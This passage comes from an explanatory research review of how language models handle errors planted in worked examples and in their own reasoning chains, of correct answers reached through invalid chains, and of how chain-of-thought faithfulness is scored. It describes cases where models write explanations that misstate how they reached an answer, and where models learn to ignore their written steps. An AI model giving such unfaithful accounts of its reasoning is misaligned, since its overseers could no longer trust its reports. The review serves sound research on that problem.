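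NoRa's results for particular models are out of date. The GPT-3.5 version it tested dates from June 2023, and the Gemini Pro version from January 2024. Gemini Pro was much better than GPT-3.5 at base-9 addition with clean examples (88.0%), but lost 66.8 points when the examples contained inaccurate thoughts at the middle ratio. It scored only 12.7% without examples, so it too depended on the prompt to learn the method. A model that can already add in base 9 relies less on the examples, so bad ones would probably hurt it less.

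### Voting, self-correction and contrastive denoising

Zhou and colleagues then tried to repair the damage. These are GPT-3.5's base-9 scores, again at the highest noise ratio.

| Method | Clean examples | Irrelevant thoughts | Inaccurate thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 46.4% | 26.6% | 6.0% |
| Self-correction | 24.3% | 12.7% | 12.3% |
| Self-consistency | 61.5% | 36.2% | 7.5% |
| One clean example added | 44.9% | 45.5% | 30.7% |
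| Contrastive denoising | 60.7% | 57.2% | 48.4% |

Self-correction, in which the model reviews and revises its own reply, halved accuracy when the examples were clean. It did better than no remedy when the examples contained inaccurate thoughts, but accuracy was still only 12.3%. Self-consistency, the vote over several sampled chains that worked well on GSM-IC, helped when the examples were clean or contained irrelevant material, but hardly at all when they contained inaccurate thoughts. Voting removes mistakes that vary between samples, but if all the samples copy the same wrong procedure, they will tend to agree on the wrong answer.

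Contrastive denoising needs one worked example known to be clean. The model sees each noisy example next to the clean one, with a note that the noisy one has a "distracted explanation" but a correct answer. It then rewrites the noisy explanation several times to match the clean one in style and logic. A filter discards any rewrite that no longer ends in the stated answer. The method then builds several prompts from the remaining rewrites, adds the clean example to each, samples answers and takes the most common one.

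Contrastive denoising raised accuracy from 6.0% to 48.4% with the worst inaccurate thoughts. Adding the clean example without rewriting anything accounted for 24.7 points of that gain, and the rewriting and the vote together added the other 17.7. Across all tasks and noise levels, the method improved accuracy by an average of 17.8 points over no remedy. On family relations, a different method did better without any clean example, by hiding parts of the prompt and having the model fill them in. It averaged 56.3% with inaccurate thoughts, compared with 50.1% for contrastive denoising.

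The filter works because NoRa's stated answers are always right. In examples from a forum, the answer may be wrong as well. The filter would then discard rewrites that correct the answer and keep those that reproduce the error.

### When noisy examples help

A year before NoRa, Zheng and Saparov (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*. They put eight worked examples in the prompt and altered none, some or all of them. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, altering all eight instead of none raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, and by 11.4 points in the best case.

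But Zheng and Saparov altered the questions in the examples, whereas Zhou and colleagues altered the reasoning. Zheng and Saparov replaced words with synonyms ("cars" became "vehicles"), repeated a sentence, or added the first intermediate result, and they altered the test question in the same way. Eight examples full of odd synonyms show a model what wording to expect and how to handle it, and their solutions are still correct. The averages above exclude typos, the only alteration for which noisy examples brought no improvement. Zheng and Saparov suspect that the models' training data already contained many typos.

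The benefit may come from noise itself or from the match between the examples and the test. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, removed this match by adding irrelevant numbers to the questions in worked examples and testing on clean questions. The examples' reasoning and answers remained correct. For instance, a question about adding 4 marbles and 7 marbles also gave their weight in kilograms, but the answer was still 11. Examples altered in such ways substantially lowered accuracy across sentiment, logic and mathematics tasks, especially for smaller models, harder tasks and larger shares of altered examples. The models ranged from Llama 2 to the recent Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4.

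Qiu and colleagues separate an example's correctness from its utility, which they define as the error rate without the example minus the error rate with it. If a model gets 20% of questions wrong without an example and 25% wrong with it, the example's utility is −5 points, even if the example is entirely correct. The 2023 result is therefore best read as showing that examples work better when they resemble the questions, so messy examples are the better choice for messy questions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work in which modified examples recovered some, but not all, of the accuracy lost on modified problems.

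Faulty reasoning in the examples matters less when the model doesn't need them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EffiReason-Bench*, deleted, reordered or repeated steps in worked examples and made small changes to numbers and connecting words. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, 500 MATH problems, CommonsenseQA and LogiQA. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting lost very little. Methods that make the model write very short notes lost more, particularly in mathematics. The contrast with NoRa isn't surprising, since this model solves 90.6% of GSM8K with no examples at all, whereas GPT-3.5 could barely add in base 9 without them. (Some models also tolerate faulty steps in training data: *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports little harm to Qwen3-4B after corrupting 5% to 20% of the training steps.)

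### A wrong number in a half-finished solution

A model can in principle ignore the numbers in a worked example, since they belong to another problem, but it can't so easily ignore a number in the solution it has to finish. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the opening steps of GSM8K's written solutions and had them complete the rest, once with the steps intact and once after one of five changes. The losses below are in percentage points.

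| Change | Example | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | 42 + 14 = 54 | 18.0 | 58 | 7 |
| Converted unit | 10 × 16 minutes = 9,600 seconds | 8.6 | 33 | 8 |
| False opinion | "The problem author thinks 14 − 12 = 4" | 2.8 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing steps | "Therefore, the answer is:" placed too early | 2.2 | 15 | 0 |
| Extra remarks | Hockey statistics between the steps | 0.4 | 6 | 0 |

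The wrong result comes from a problem in which Mark has 14 buttons, receives three times as many from Shane and gives half of the total to Sam. Mark should end up with 28. Given an altered total of 54 instead of 56, GPT-4o-mini halved it and answered 27. Its later arithmetic was correct, but the chain as a whole was invalid.

Larger models lost far fewer points to wrong results. Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3B lost 56 and 58 points, two models with 8 billion parameters lost 29 and 35, and the open models with more than 100 billion lost between 3 and 8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost nothing. In the line that Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted, the loss shrinks by 17 points for every tenfold increase in size. It shrinks by only 3 to 4 points for converted units, false opinions and missing steps, and hardly at all for extra remarks. The line is a rough guide because the sizes of the closed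 models are unknown, and Aravindan and Kejriwal assumed 1 or 1.5 trillion parameters for them. GPT-4o-mini, which they put at 1 trillion, lost 25 points.

The paper's abstract reports that converted units cause a 20–30% loss even for the largest models, but the individual scores show losses of 1 to 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the open models above 100 billion parameters. Some of those losses may not be mistakes, because a step changed from 160 minutes to 9,600 seconds is still true. Answering 9,600 is wrong if the question asks for minutes, but if it asks only how long something takes, 9,600 seconds is a correct answer that the grading marks as wrong. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge this difficulty.

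The figure for extra remarks is even harder to interpret. In that test the model sees the whole original solution, which in the printed examples already includes the final answer, so it only has to find the answer among the remarks. Even Ministral 3B scored 99% on the clean version, compared with 80% on the clean version of the wrong-result test. A loss of 0.4 points therefore doesn't show that irrelevant remarks are harmless while the reasoning is still unfinished. The test with false opinions is also mild, because the correct sum appears right beside the false one.

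Models that recovered did so in different ways. In one problem, the altered solution gives Carmen $89 instead of $33. Gemini 3 Flash recalculated the amount and wrote that the partial solution "had a typo". Mistral Large wrote that it would review the steps and correct any mistakes, then used $33 without mentioning the $89. Both responses get full credit for accuracy, although only Gemini's identifies the error.

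#### When the final line outweighs the steps

The effect of an altered step on accuracy depends partly on whether the step contains the answer. GSM8K solutions usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 3B complete solutions with errors throughout the last third, and accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the line that states the answer, kept the other steps, and introduced the same kinds of error, accuracy fell by 4 points.

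The reverse test kept every step correct and changed only the final line. Models with 7 billion parameters almost never gave the right answer. Phi-4, with 14 billion, followed the wrong line in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5 32B in about 1%. So a large drop in accuracy in a small model can mean that it copied the last number in its input, which also complicates using injected errors to score faithfulness. Ministral 3B's reply to the false opinion in the table fits this pattern. Its input contained 14 − 12 = 2, followed by the claim that the author thinks the result is 4, and it answered 4.

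### Seven changes to a reasoning model's own chain

A model may treat a partial solution from a dataset differently from one it wrote itself. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) therefore plants errors in the first 100 tokens of a model's own solution and, for comparison, in text that the model didn't write. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) places a bad thought at the very start of the reasoning.

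*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, ICLR 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers collected correct chains from nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each chain at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven changes, and let the same model continue eight times. A model counts as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer. The experiment used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems and produced about 2.9 million chains.

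Two of the changes are harmless in content, with another model either writing a correct next step or paraphrasing the whole chain so far. Two more add noise, either by scattering random characters through the last step or by replacing that step with a Wikipedia paragraph. The other three are meant to mislead. They add a wrong next step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain about an unrelated subject.

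One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is written in front of it. When a paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution interrupted the chain, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it. When the inserted text began a discussion of bias in machine learning, the model continued with facial recognition before it detected that it had gone off track.

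Most models recovered from most of the changes and scored close to perfect. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and larger models were generally more robust. Von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five wrong steps into the same logic chain, starting about 30% of the way through, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between one wrong step and the next. The table shows how often the models still reached the right answer.

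| Model | One wrong step | Five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 63.4% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |

Recovery depended far more on the model that continued the chain than on the one that started it. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued damaged chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model was robust on 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B, only slightly above the 65.3% it reached on its own chains.

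The distilled Llama 8B looks much sturdier than Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 96% to 61% after a wrong result in *Fragile Thoughts*. Training on long chains with frequent checks is a plausible reason. But the tests differ in their problems, in who wrote the chain and in how much an inserted error matters, so the size of the gap means little.

The recovery rates may also somewhat overstate how well the models recover from errors. Qwen 2.5 32B was instructed to write wrong steps, but the example that von Recum and colleagues print is correct. In it, the three-digit number is 500 plus the original number and 12 less than nine times the original, which matches the problem. If many inserted steps are like this one, the models often had no error to recover from.

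Another flaw has the opposite effect. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had already solved, so some of the weakest model's failures would probably have happened without any change, as with GSM-IC.

### The cost of recovering

Recovery makes chains longer. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each new chain, excluding the inserted text, with that of the original. The means and medians below are calculated from their figures for the nine models.

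| Change | Mean | Median | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +50% | +6% | +8% |
| Paraphrase of the chain so far | +28% | −37% | −44% |
| Random characters | +86% | +18% | +6% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +229% | +158% | +167% |
| Wrong step | +58% | +16% | +16% |
| Invented fact | +64% | +20% | +18% |
| Unrelated chain | +96% | +35% | +35% |

The means are misleading because of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose chains grew by at least 330% after every change, even a harmless paraphrase or a correct next step. Correcting errors therefore can't explain most of that growth. A typical model writes about a sixth more text when it recovers from a wrong step, and far more after a Wikipedia paragraph that contains nothing false about the problem.

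The effect on confidence is less clear, because von Recum and colleagues measured expressions of doubt in the text, not the probability a model assigns to its answer. A language model classified whether each of the 20 sentences after a change expressed doubt. In undisturbed chains, about 15% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after noise and misleading steps, then returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in chains that later reached the right answer.

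Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The rewritten chains had lost most of their hesitations, and the models continued in the same assured tone, with expressions of doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Most models also stopped sooner, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models correct themselves. But lost content could explain part of the drop, because GPT-5.1 classified 2% to 8% of the paraphrases as not equivalent to the originals.

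Von Recum and colleagues tested the effect of doubt more directly by adding the word "Wait" straight after each change to the reasoning on the logic problems. This increased the share of problems on which models were robust by an average of 20.5 percentage points when an unrelated chain had interrupted the reasoning early on, but by only 0.9 points after an early wrong step. Most models already recovered from wrong steps, which left less room for improvement, but the word seems to be better at helping a model return to its subject than at helping it find a mistake.

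## Right answers with invalid chains

Most of the noise tests so far can't detect when noise damages the reasoning chain but leaves the answer right. GSM-DC is an exception because it also scores the steps and the path.

### Changing the chain but not the answer: MATCHA

*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Misaligning Reasoning with Answers*) introduces MATCHA (Misaligned Answer and Thought Chain). This method searches for small changes to a question that keep the model's answer correct but make its chain wrong. In one question, Joan has 9 blue balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. After MATCHA inserted a few meaningless tokens, the last part of the question read "amps-bal and Jessica has 2 blue balloons". A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 still gave the right total, 16, but its chain then counted "Amps-bal" as a fourth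 person with 2 balloons and reached 18.

MATCHA looks for changes that make this quantity as large as possible:

L = L_c − λL_a

L_c is a cross-entropy that grows as the change moves the model's predictions for the chain away from those for the original question, and L_a is the same measure for the answer. The factor λ adjusts for the different lengths of the chain and the answer. A change therefore scores best when it disturbs the chain but has little effect on the answer. A chain with a large L_c can still be right, so GPT-3.5 compares the new chain with the original and judges whether it is wrong.

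In the main version, the inserted tokens amount to 20% of the question's length. The table shows the success rate, which is the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct while the judge marked the chain wrong. SingleEq contains one-step arithmetic problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that need everyday knowledge.

| Model | SingleEq | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
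| Llama 3 8B | 10.2% | 14.7% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.6% | 17.9% | 14.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 5.2% | 9.1% | 18.9% |

Every model did worse on the multi-step and commonsense questions than on SingleEq. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a contrast with "logical" tasks, but they used no separate set of logic problems, so the contrast is with one-step arithmetic. Longer chains also have more steps where an error can occur.

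Another version of MATCHA leaves the text unchanged and slightly shifts the vectors that represent it inside the model. Its success rate reached 33.1% for the distilled model on StrategyQA. The permitted shift was six times as large on StrategyQA as on GSM8K, so these results can't show which kind of question is more fragile.

Despite the paper's title, the answers were not very robust. On GSM8K, the inserted tokens made between 46% and 74% of the correct answers wrong, depending on the model. Among the answers that stayed correct, the judge rejected 27% of Llama's chains, 9% of Qwen 2.5's and 47% of Zephyr's. These percentages are a better measure of the flawed reasoning that answer accuracy misses, because they exclude questions where a wrong answer already revealed the damage.

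Random tokens, chosen without any search, succeeded 10.0% of the time for Llama on GSM8K, compared with 14.7% for the full method. Some of the successes may be judging errors, because the judge agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how often it would reject a second chain for an unchanged question. But the judge didn't reject chains indiscriminately, since the success rate was zero when MATCHA shifted the vectors for Mistral on SingleEq.

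### An answer written before its chain

MATCHA's main weakness is that the model must state its answer before it writes the chain. Jiang and colleagues defend this order by arguing that damage to an ordinary chain often carries over into the answer, which makes it hard to study the chain alone. But an answer stated first can't depend on a chain written afterward, so the design itself causes part of the loose connection between chain and answer that the experiment reports.

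The order also restricts the test to unusual questions. MATCHA alters only questions that the model has already answered correctly, which on GSM8K are the minority it can solve without a chain. Llama 3 8B solved only 16.1% of GSM8K this way, and no model solved more than 24.8%. The slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B solved 82.3% of the clean questions in the punctuation tests described earlier, where it reasoned first. MATCHA's 14.7% success rate on Llama 3 8B comes to about 31 questions. Replies were also limited to 256 tokens, far fewer than a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would normally use.

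MATCHA is better evidence about explanations that a user requests after seeing an answer. In one example, Jessica spends $10.22 on a cat toy and $11.73 on a cage, and the inserted text splits the first price into "$10.2 SIG 2". Qwen 2.5 gave the correct total, $21.95. Its explanation then used $10.25, reached $21.98, and attributed the difference to rounding. The model had evidently recovered the right price when it answered, but a reader of the explanation would think it hadn't.

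### Checking every step by program: iGSM

Testing ordinary chains requires a model that reasons before it answers, and preferably a check that doesn't rely on a judge. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) had both in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, where they trained small models on problems from iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems and their dependency graphs. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) created iGSM in *Physics of Language Models*. They found that models trained on it could solve longer problems than any in their training data, usually without unnecessary calculations, and took this as evidence that the models had learned to reason and plan.

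In one iGSM problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does each salt marsh have?

As in GSM-DC, the arithmetic is modular, here modulo 23. The marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which reduces to 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which reduces to 14. The walruses are a distractor. No sentence gives the number of organs per manatee, so the model has to work out which body parts to add.

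A program reads each chain and makes four checks:

- Every step uses only quantities that the chain has already defined.
- Every step uses exactly the inputs that the dependency graph requires.
- The arithmetic is right.
- The chain ends with the quantity that the question asks for.

Suppose a model calculates the organs per manatee by adding the 21 manatees, instead of the 21 salivary glands, to the 18 ilea. The final answer is still 14, but the chain fails the dependency check because it added animals to organs. The check is arguably too strict here, since the two numbers are equal in the text and a person could fairly substitute one for the other. The program is too lenient in another respect, because it ignores how a step combines its inputs. It passed 109 chains with wrong answers on the longest problems.

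Puduppully and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model only on correct chains for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on 4,096 problems of each length.

| Result | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Share of correct answers with an invalid chain | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Share of those invalid chains that passed the syntax and arithmetic checks | 95.0% | 78.1% | 51.2% |

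At 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers had an invalid chain, and 384 of those chains passed every check that doesn't require comparing the chain with the problem. In 377 of the 384, a step used the wrong quantity. The program recorded no arithmetic errors in the 750 invalid chains, so rechecking the arithmetic would have caught none of them.

In 234 of the 377 chains, the answer was still right because the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or led to the same result. In another 119, the model later multiplied the error by zero. Zeros are unusually common in iGSM, where about 15% of the answers are 0, so errors probably disappear more often than they would in ordinary word problems. A person might accept some of the 234 substitutions. Removing all of them would still leave 21.7% of correct answers with an invalid chain, down from 31.6%.

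Two further training runs produced similar shares, about 32% and 29%. But these models were weaker than the ones Ye and colleagues trained with the same recipe. On problems with 23 operations, Puduppully and colleagues' main model got both the answer and the chain right 39.7% of the time, compared with the 76.8% Ye and colleagues reported. In a better model, the share of invalid chains might not rise until the problems are longer.

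### Scrambled and swapped training chains

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately corrupted chains, each followed by the correct answer. For some models, they shuffled the words and symbols in the first few steps and left the rest of the chain intact. For others, they replaced the whole chain with one from an unrelated problem. The table shows answer accuracy.

| Training chains | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
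|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of steps scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of steps scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| No chain | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| From an unrelated problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The model trained with 10% of the steps scrambled was as accurate as the one trained on correct chains, but none of its chains passed the checker. It had learned to begin with a scrambled block and then write normal steps. One unreadable block is enough to fail a chain, so "no valid chains" overstates the damage. However, scrambling 10% of the steps affected about 21% of the tokens, because Puduppully and colleagues always scrambled whole sentences.

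The models got some use from the scrambled blocks. In one chain from a model trained with 30% scrambling, the first readable step used the correct value 13, which had appeared only in the unreadable block, not in the question. At 15 operations, this model was also far more accurate than the one trained without chains. A chain can therefore contribute to the answer even when neither a person nor a program can follow it.

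Given a short problem about the number of bones in a shark, one model trained on swapped chains wrote about canned peas, broth and chicken wings, then correctly answered 11. It solved 81.7% of problems of up to 15 operations, but the model trained without chains did better. Both solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, which they evidently could do internally. At 15 operations, the model trained on swapped chains scored 19.9%, only slightly above the roughly 15% it could get by always answering 0. The contents of the chain matter most when a problem is too long for the model to solve without writing anything down.

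Puduppully and colleagues also challenge the claim that short solutions show planning. Every training question asks for the last quantity in the dependency graph, so a model that just calculates towards the end will seem to select what the question needs. When they asked about a different quantity in the same 20-operation problems, the share of correct answers whose chains had unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more distractors. Nearly all the extra steps belonged to the solution of the original question, which looks like a habit from training. But more than 90% of the chains still contained only what the new question required, so the evidence against planning is weaker than Puduppully and colleagues suggest.

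None of these experiments measures faithfulness, as Puduppully and colleagues point out, and some of the invalid chains may accurately record what the model did. They also warn against extrapolating to the leading models from small ones trained from scratch on synthetic problems.

### Flawed steps in newer models' solutions

Newer models make similar mistakes, but most have little to do with how the solution reaches its answer. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. In eight of the 24, the model later corrected the error or abandoned the line of thought that contained it. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that didn't affect the answer.

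Only two solutions reached the right answer without a sound argument. Part of one question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its reasoning was about the amplitude, which also falls.

These figures are less exact than iGSM's. Language models labelled all of the solutions, and physicists labelled 174 of them. On those 174, the two sets of labels agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions. The models that wrote the solutions had been told to present their work in numbered steps, so the solutions may be tidier than the raw chains behind them.

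Raw chains contain many more abandoned mistakes. In *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), Gemini models marked wrong steps and traced which earlier steps each later one relied on. In chains from three open reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps never fed into the final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% fed into a wrong one. Failing a long chain for a single wrong step, as the iGSM checker does, would therefore reject many chains that reach their answer through sound steps.

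Separating serious flaws from minor ones helps distinguish chains with correct answers from chains with wrong ones. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to examine chains that Nemotron 3 Super wrote for the 2026 AIME. Chains with correct answers averaged 0.99 defects, of which the panel considered 0.17 fatal. Chains with wrong answers averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal. Defects overall were about five times as common in chains with wrong answers, and fatal defects were about 14 times as common.

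### When noise in training makes the chain irrelevant

Puduppully and colleagues spoiled the training chains in ways that anyone could see. Real training data is more likely to contain occasional wrong numbers. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this case with tiny three-layer models and problems that need only one written step:

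2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The answer is 96 because the arithmetic is modulo 97, which turns −1 into 96. Wang and colleagues then added two kinds of noise to the training data. Prompt noise replaces one of the first two numbers in the problem (the 2 or the 9) with a random number. Reasoning noise replaces the result in the written step (the 18) with a random number. The final answer is still the one for the original problem. A model can therefore learn to calculate the answer from the written step or directly from the problem, and the noise determines which is more reliable.

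The paper defines faithfulness in two ways. Under the consistency-based definition, a model is faithful if both the step and the answer are correct for every problem. This is close to validity, and a wrong chain counts as unfaithful even if the wrong step produced the wrong answer.

The intervention-based definition requires the answer to follow from whatever step is in the chain. Suppose an experimenter changes 18 − 19 to 50 − 19. A model that uses the written step will answer 31, which Wang and colleagues call stepwise reasoning. If the model still answers 96, it has ignored the step and worked from the problem, which they call skip-step reasoning. To be perfectly faithful, a model must always reason stepwise and write the correct step when the experimenter doesn't intervene. The main measure is the share of answers that stay the same after a random change to the step. This share should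 be close to 0 for a stepwise model and 1 for a skip-step model.

Wang and colleagues found a critical level of reasoning noise that depends on the level of prompt noise. Below this critical level, the models reasoned step by step and almost never gave a right answer after a wrong step. Both kinds of unfaithfulness rose sharply above it. The table shows three of their settings.

| Prompt noise | Reasoning noise | What the trained model used |
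|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | The written step |
| 10% | 10% | Both, with its guesses spread over all the numbers if they disagreed |
| 1% | 10% | The problem, regardless of the step |

The models kept using the written step even when it was slightly less reliable than the problem. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, because using the step takes one operation and skipping it takes two. They tested this with three-operation problems, which made skipping the step harder, and the models tolerated more reasoning noise before they began skipping it. This fits the iGSM results, where models could do without a meaningful chain only on short problems.

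The threshold may not apply to large models. The chains have only one step, the training answers are always right, and Wang and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. Even in these small models, a different random seed could change when the switch happened and which kind of reasoning the model ended up with.

In the setting with 1% prompt noise and 10% reasoning noise, the model first learned to use the written step, which gave it about 90% accuracy because a tenth of the steps were wrong. With more training, it began to ignore the step and its accuracy rose to about 99%, so measuring accuracy alone would show only an improvement.

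## How automatic faithfulness scores are computed

A model's internal computation is hard to observe, so automatic faithfulness scores rely on indirect evidence. Some methods edit the chain of thought and record whether the answer changes. Others add a hint to the question and check whether the chain mentions it, or use another model to judge whether the chain is faithful.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

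Many current scores build on four tests from Lanham and colleagues, who ran them on a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, split each one into sentences, changed the chain, and asked the model for the most likely answer.

In the early-answering test, the model answers after seeing none of the sentences in its chain, then after one, then after two, and so on. Researchers count how often these answers match the one it gave after the full chain. If the answer is the same from the first sentence onward, the later sentences probably didn't affect it. In the adding-mistakes test, which produced the earlier television example, another model writes an error into one sentence and the original model continues from there.

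Paraphrasing and filler text test two other ways a chain could mislead readers. The wording could carry information that readers miss, in which case rewording the chain should lower accuracy. Lanham and colleagues had a model that wasn't given the question reword the start of each chain, and accuracy hardly changed. A model could also use the extra tokens for computation that it doesn't write down. If so, replacing the chain with a row of dots should also improve accuracy, but no number of dots did.

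Early answering and adding mistakes are each scored by the area over a curve. The curve plots the share of answers that still match the original against how much of the chain the model is given. For example, if 40% of answers for four-sentence chains match with no chain, 50% after one sentence, 70% after two, 90% after three and 100% after all four, the shares that differ are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. With straight lines between the points, the area above the curve is 0.25 × (0.6/2 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0/2) = 0.30. An area of 0 means that the answer never changed. The score for a whole dataset is the average of the areas for different chain lengths, weighted by how common each length is.

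| Dataset | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
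| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On every dataset, adding mistakes to the reasoning changed the answer more often than cutting steps from it. A wrong step may mislead a model more than a missing one, but part of the difference could be due to chance, because the model samples a new continuation after each mistake.

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a less compute-intensive measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight datasets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, agreement rose with model size and was higher for easier problems. They concluded that larger models write less faithful chains on most of these tasks, and suggested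 that a smaller model may be the better choice when the explanation matters. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the conclusion has not held up well, for reasons given at the end of this section.

### Deleting one step at a time

The step-removal score applies the same idea to single steps. It uses the probability of the answer, which can shift even when the answer itself stays the same. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* gives the formula:

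score = (1/T) × Σᵢ |P(a | full chain) − P(a | chain without step i)|

Here T is the number of steps, a is the answer the model gave, and the sum runs over every step.

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 after a three-step chain, and deleting the steps one at a time changes that probability to 0.85, 0.30 and 0.80. The score is the average of the changes (0.05, 0.60 and 0.10), which is 0.25. For another chain that also starts from 0.90, the deletions leave 0.88, 0.86 and 0.87, so the score is 0.03.

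The answer is usually taken to depend on the chain that scores 0.25 and hardly at all on the one that scores 0.03. But the low score may be due to the model's ability to redo the missing work. If the model can add 12 and 8, it can still reach 20 when that step is deleted from Sara's apple problem, even if it originally used the step to get there. *Two Regimes* also points out the reverse problem. When a chain justifies an answer that the model couldn't have reached by itself, the model can't replace a missing step, so the chain scores high.

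Averaging over steps can also give the long chains of reasoning models low scores even when they contain a step the answer depends on. If one step scores 0.60 and the other 29 score 0, the chain scores 0.02. The formula also ignores the direction of each change, so a step that misled the model raises the score as much as one that helped.

Deletion also leaves the later steps in place. In the chain for Janet's ducks, deleting 16 - 3 - 4 = 9 still leaves 9 × 2 = 18 for the model to read. *LIFT* (2025), which describes a training method for faithfulness, therefore measures the effect of changing a step twice, once with the later steps kept and once with the model rewriting them. If the last step computes the answer, changing an earlier step has little or no effect when the later steps are kept. Scores are typically higher when the model rewrites the later steps, because the change can then carry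 through to the answer.

#### Step removal without probabilities

Researchers often can't get the probabilities they need from closed models. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) instead measure necessity, which is how often the answer changes when they delete one sentence of the chain, and sufficiency, which is how often the model gives its original answer when shown only one sentence of the chain. Their score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). On GSM8K, GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 8.8% and a sufficiency of 80.3%, so its score was 0.088 × 0.197, or about 0.017. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.005 and o4-mini scored 0.86.

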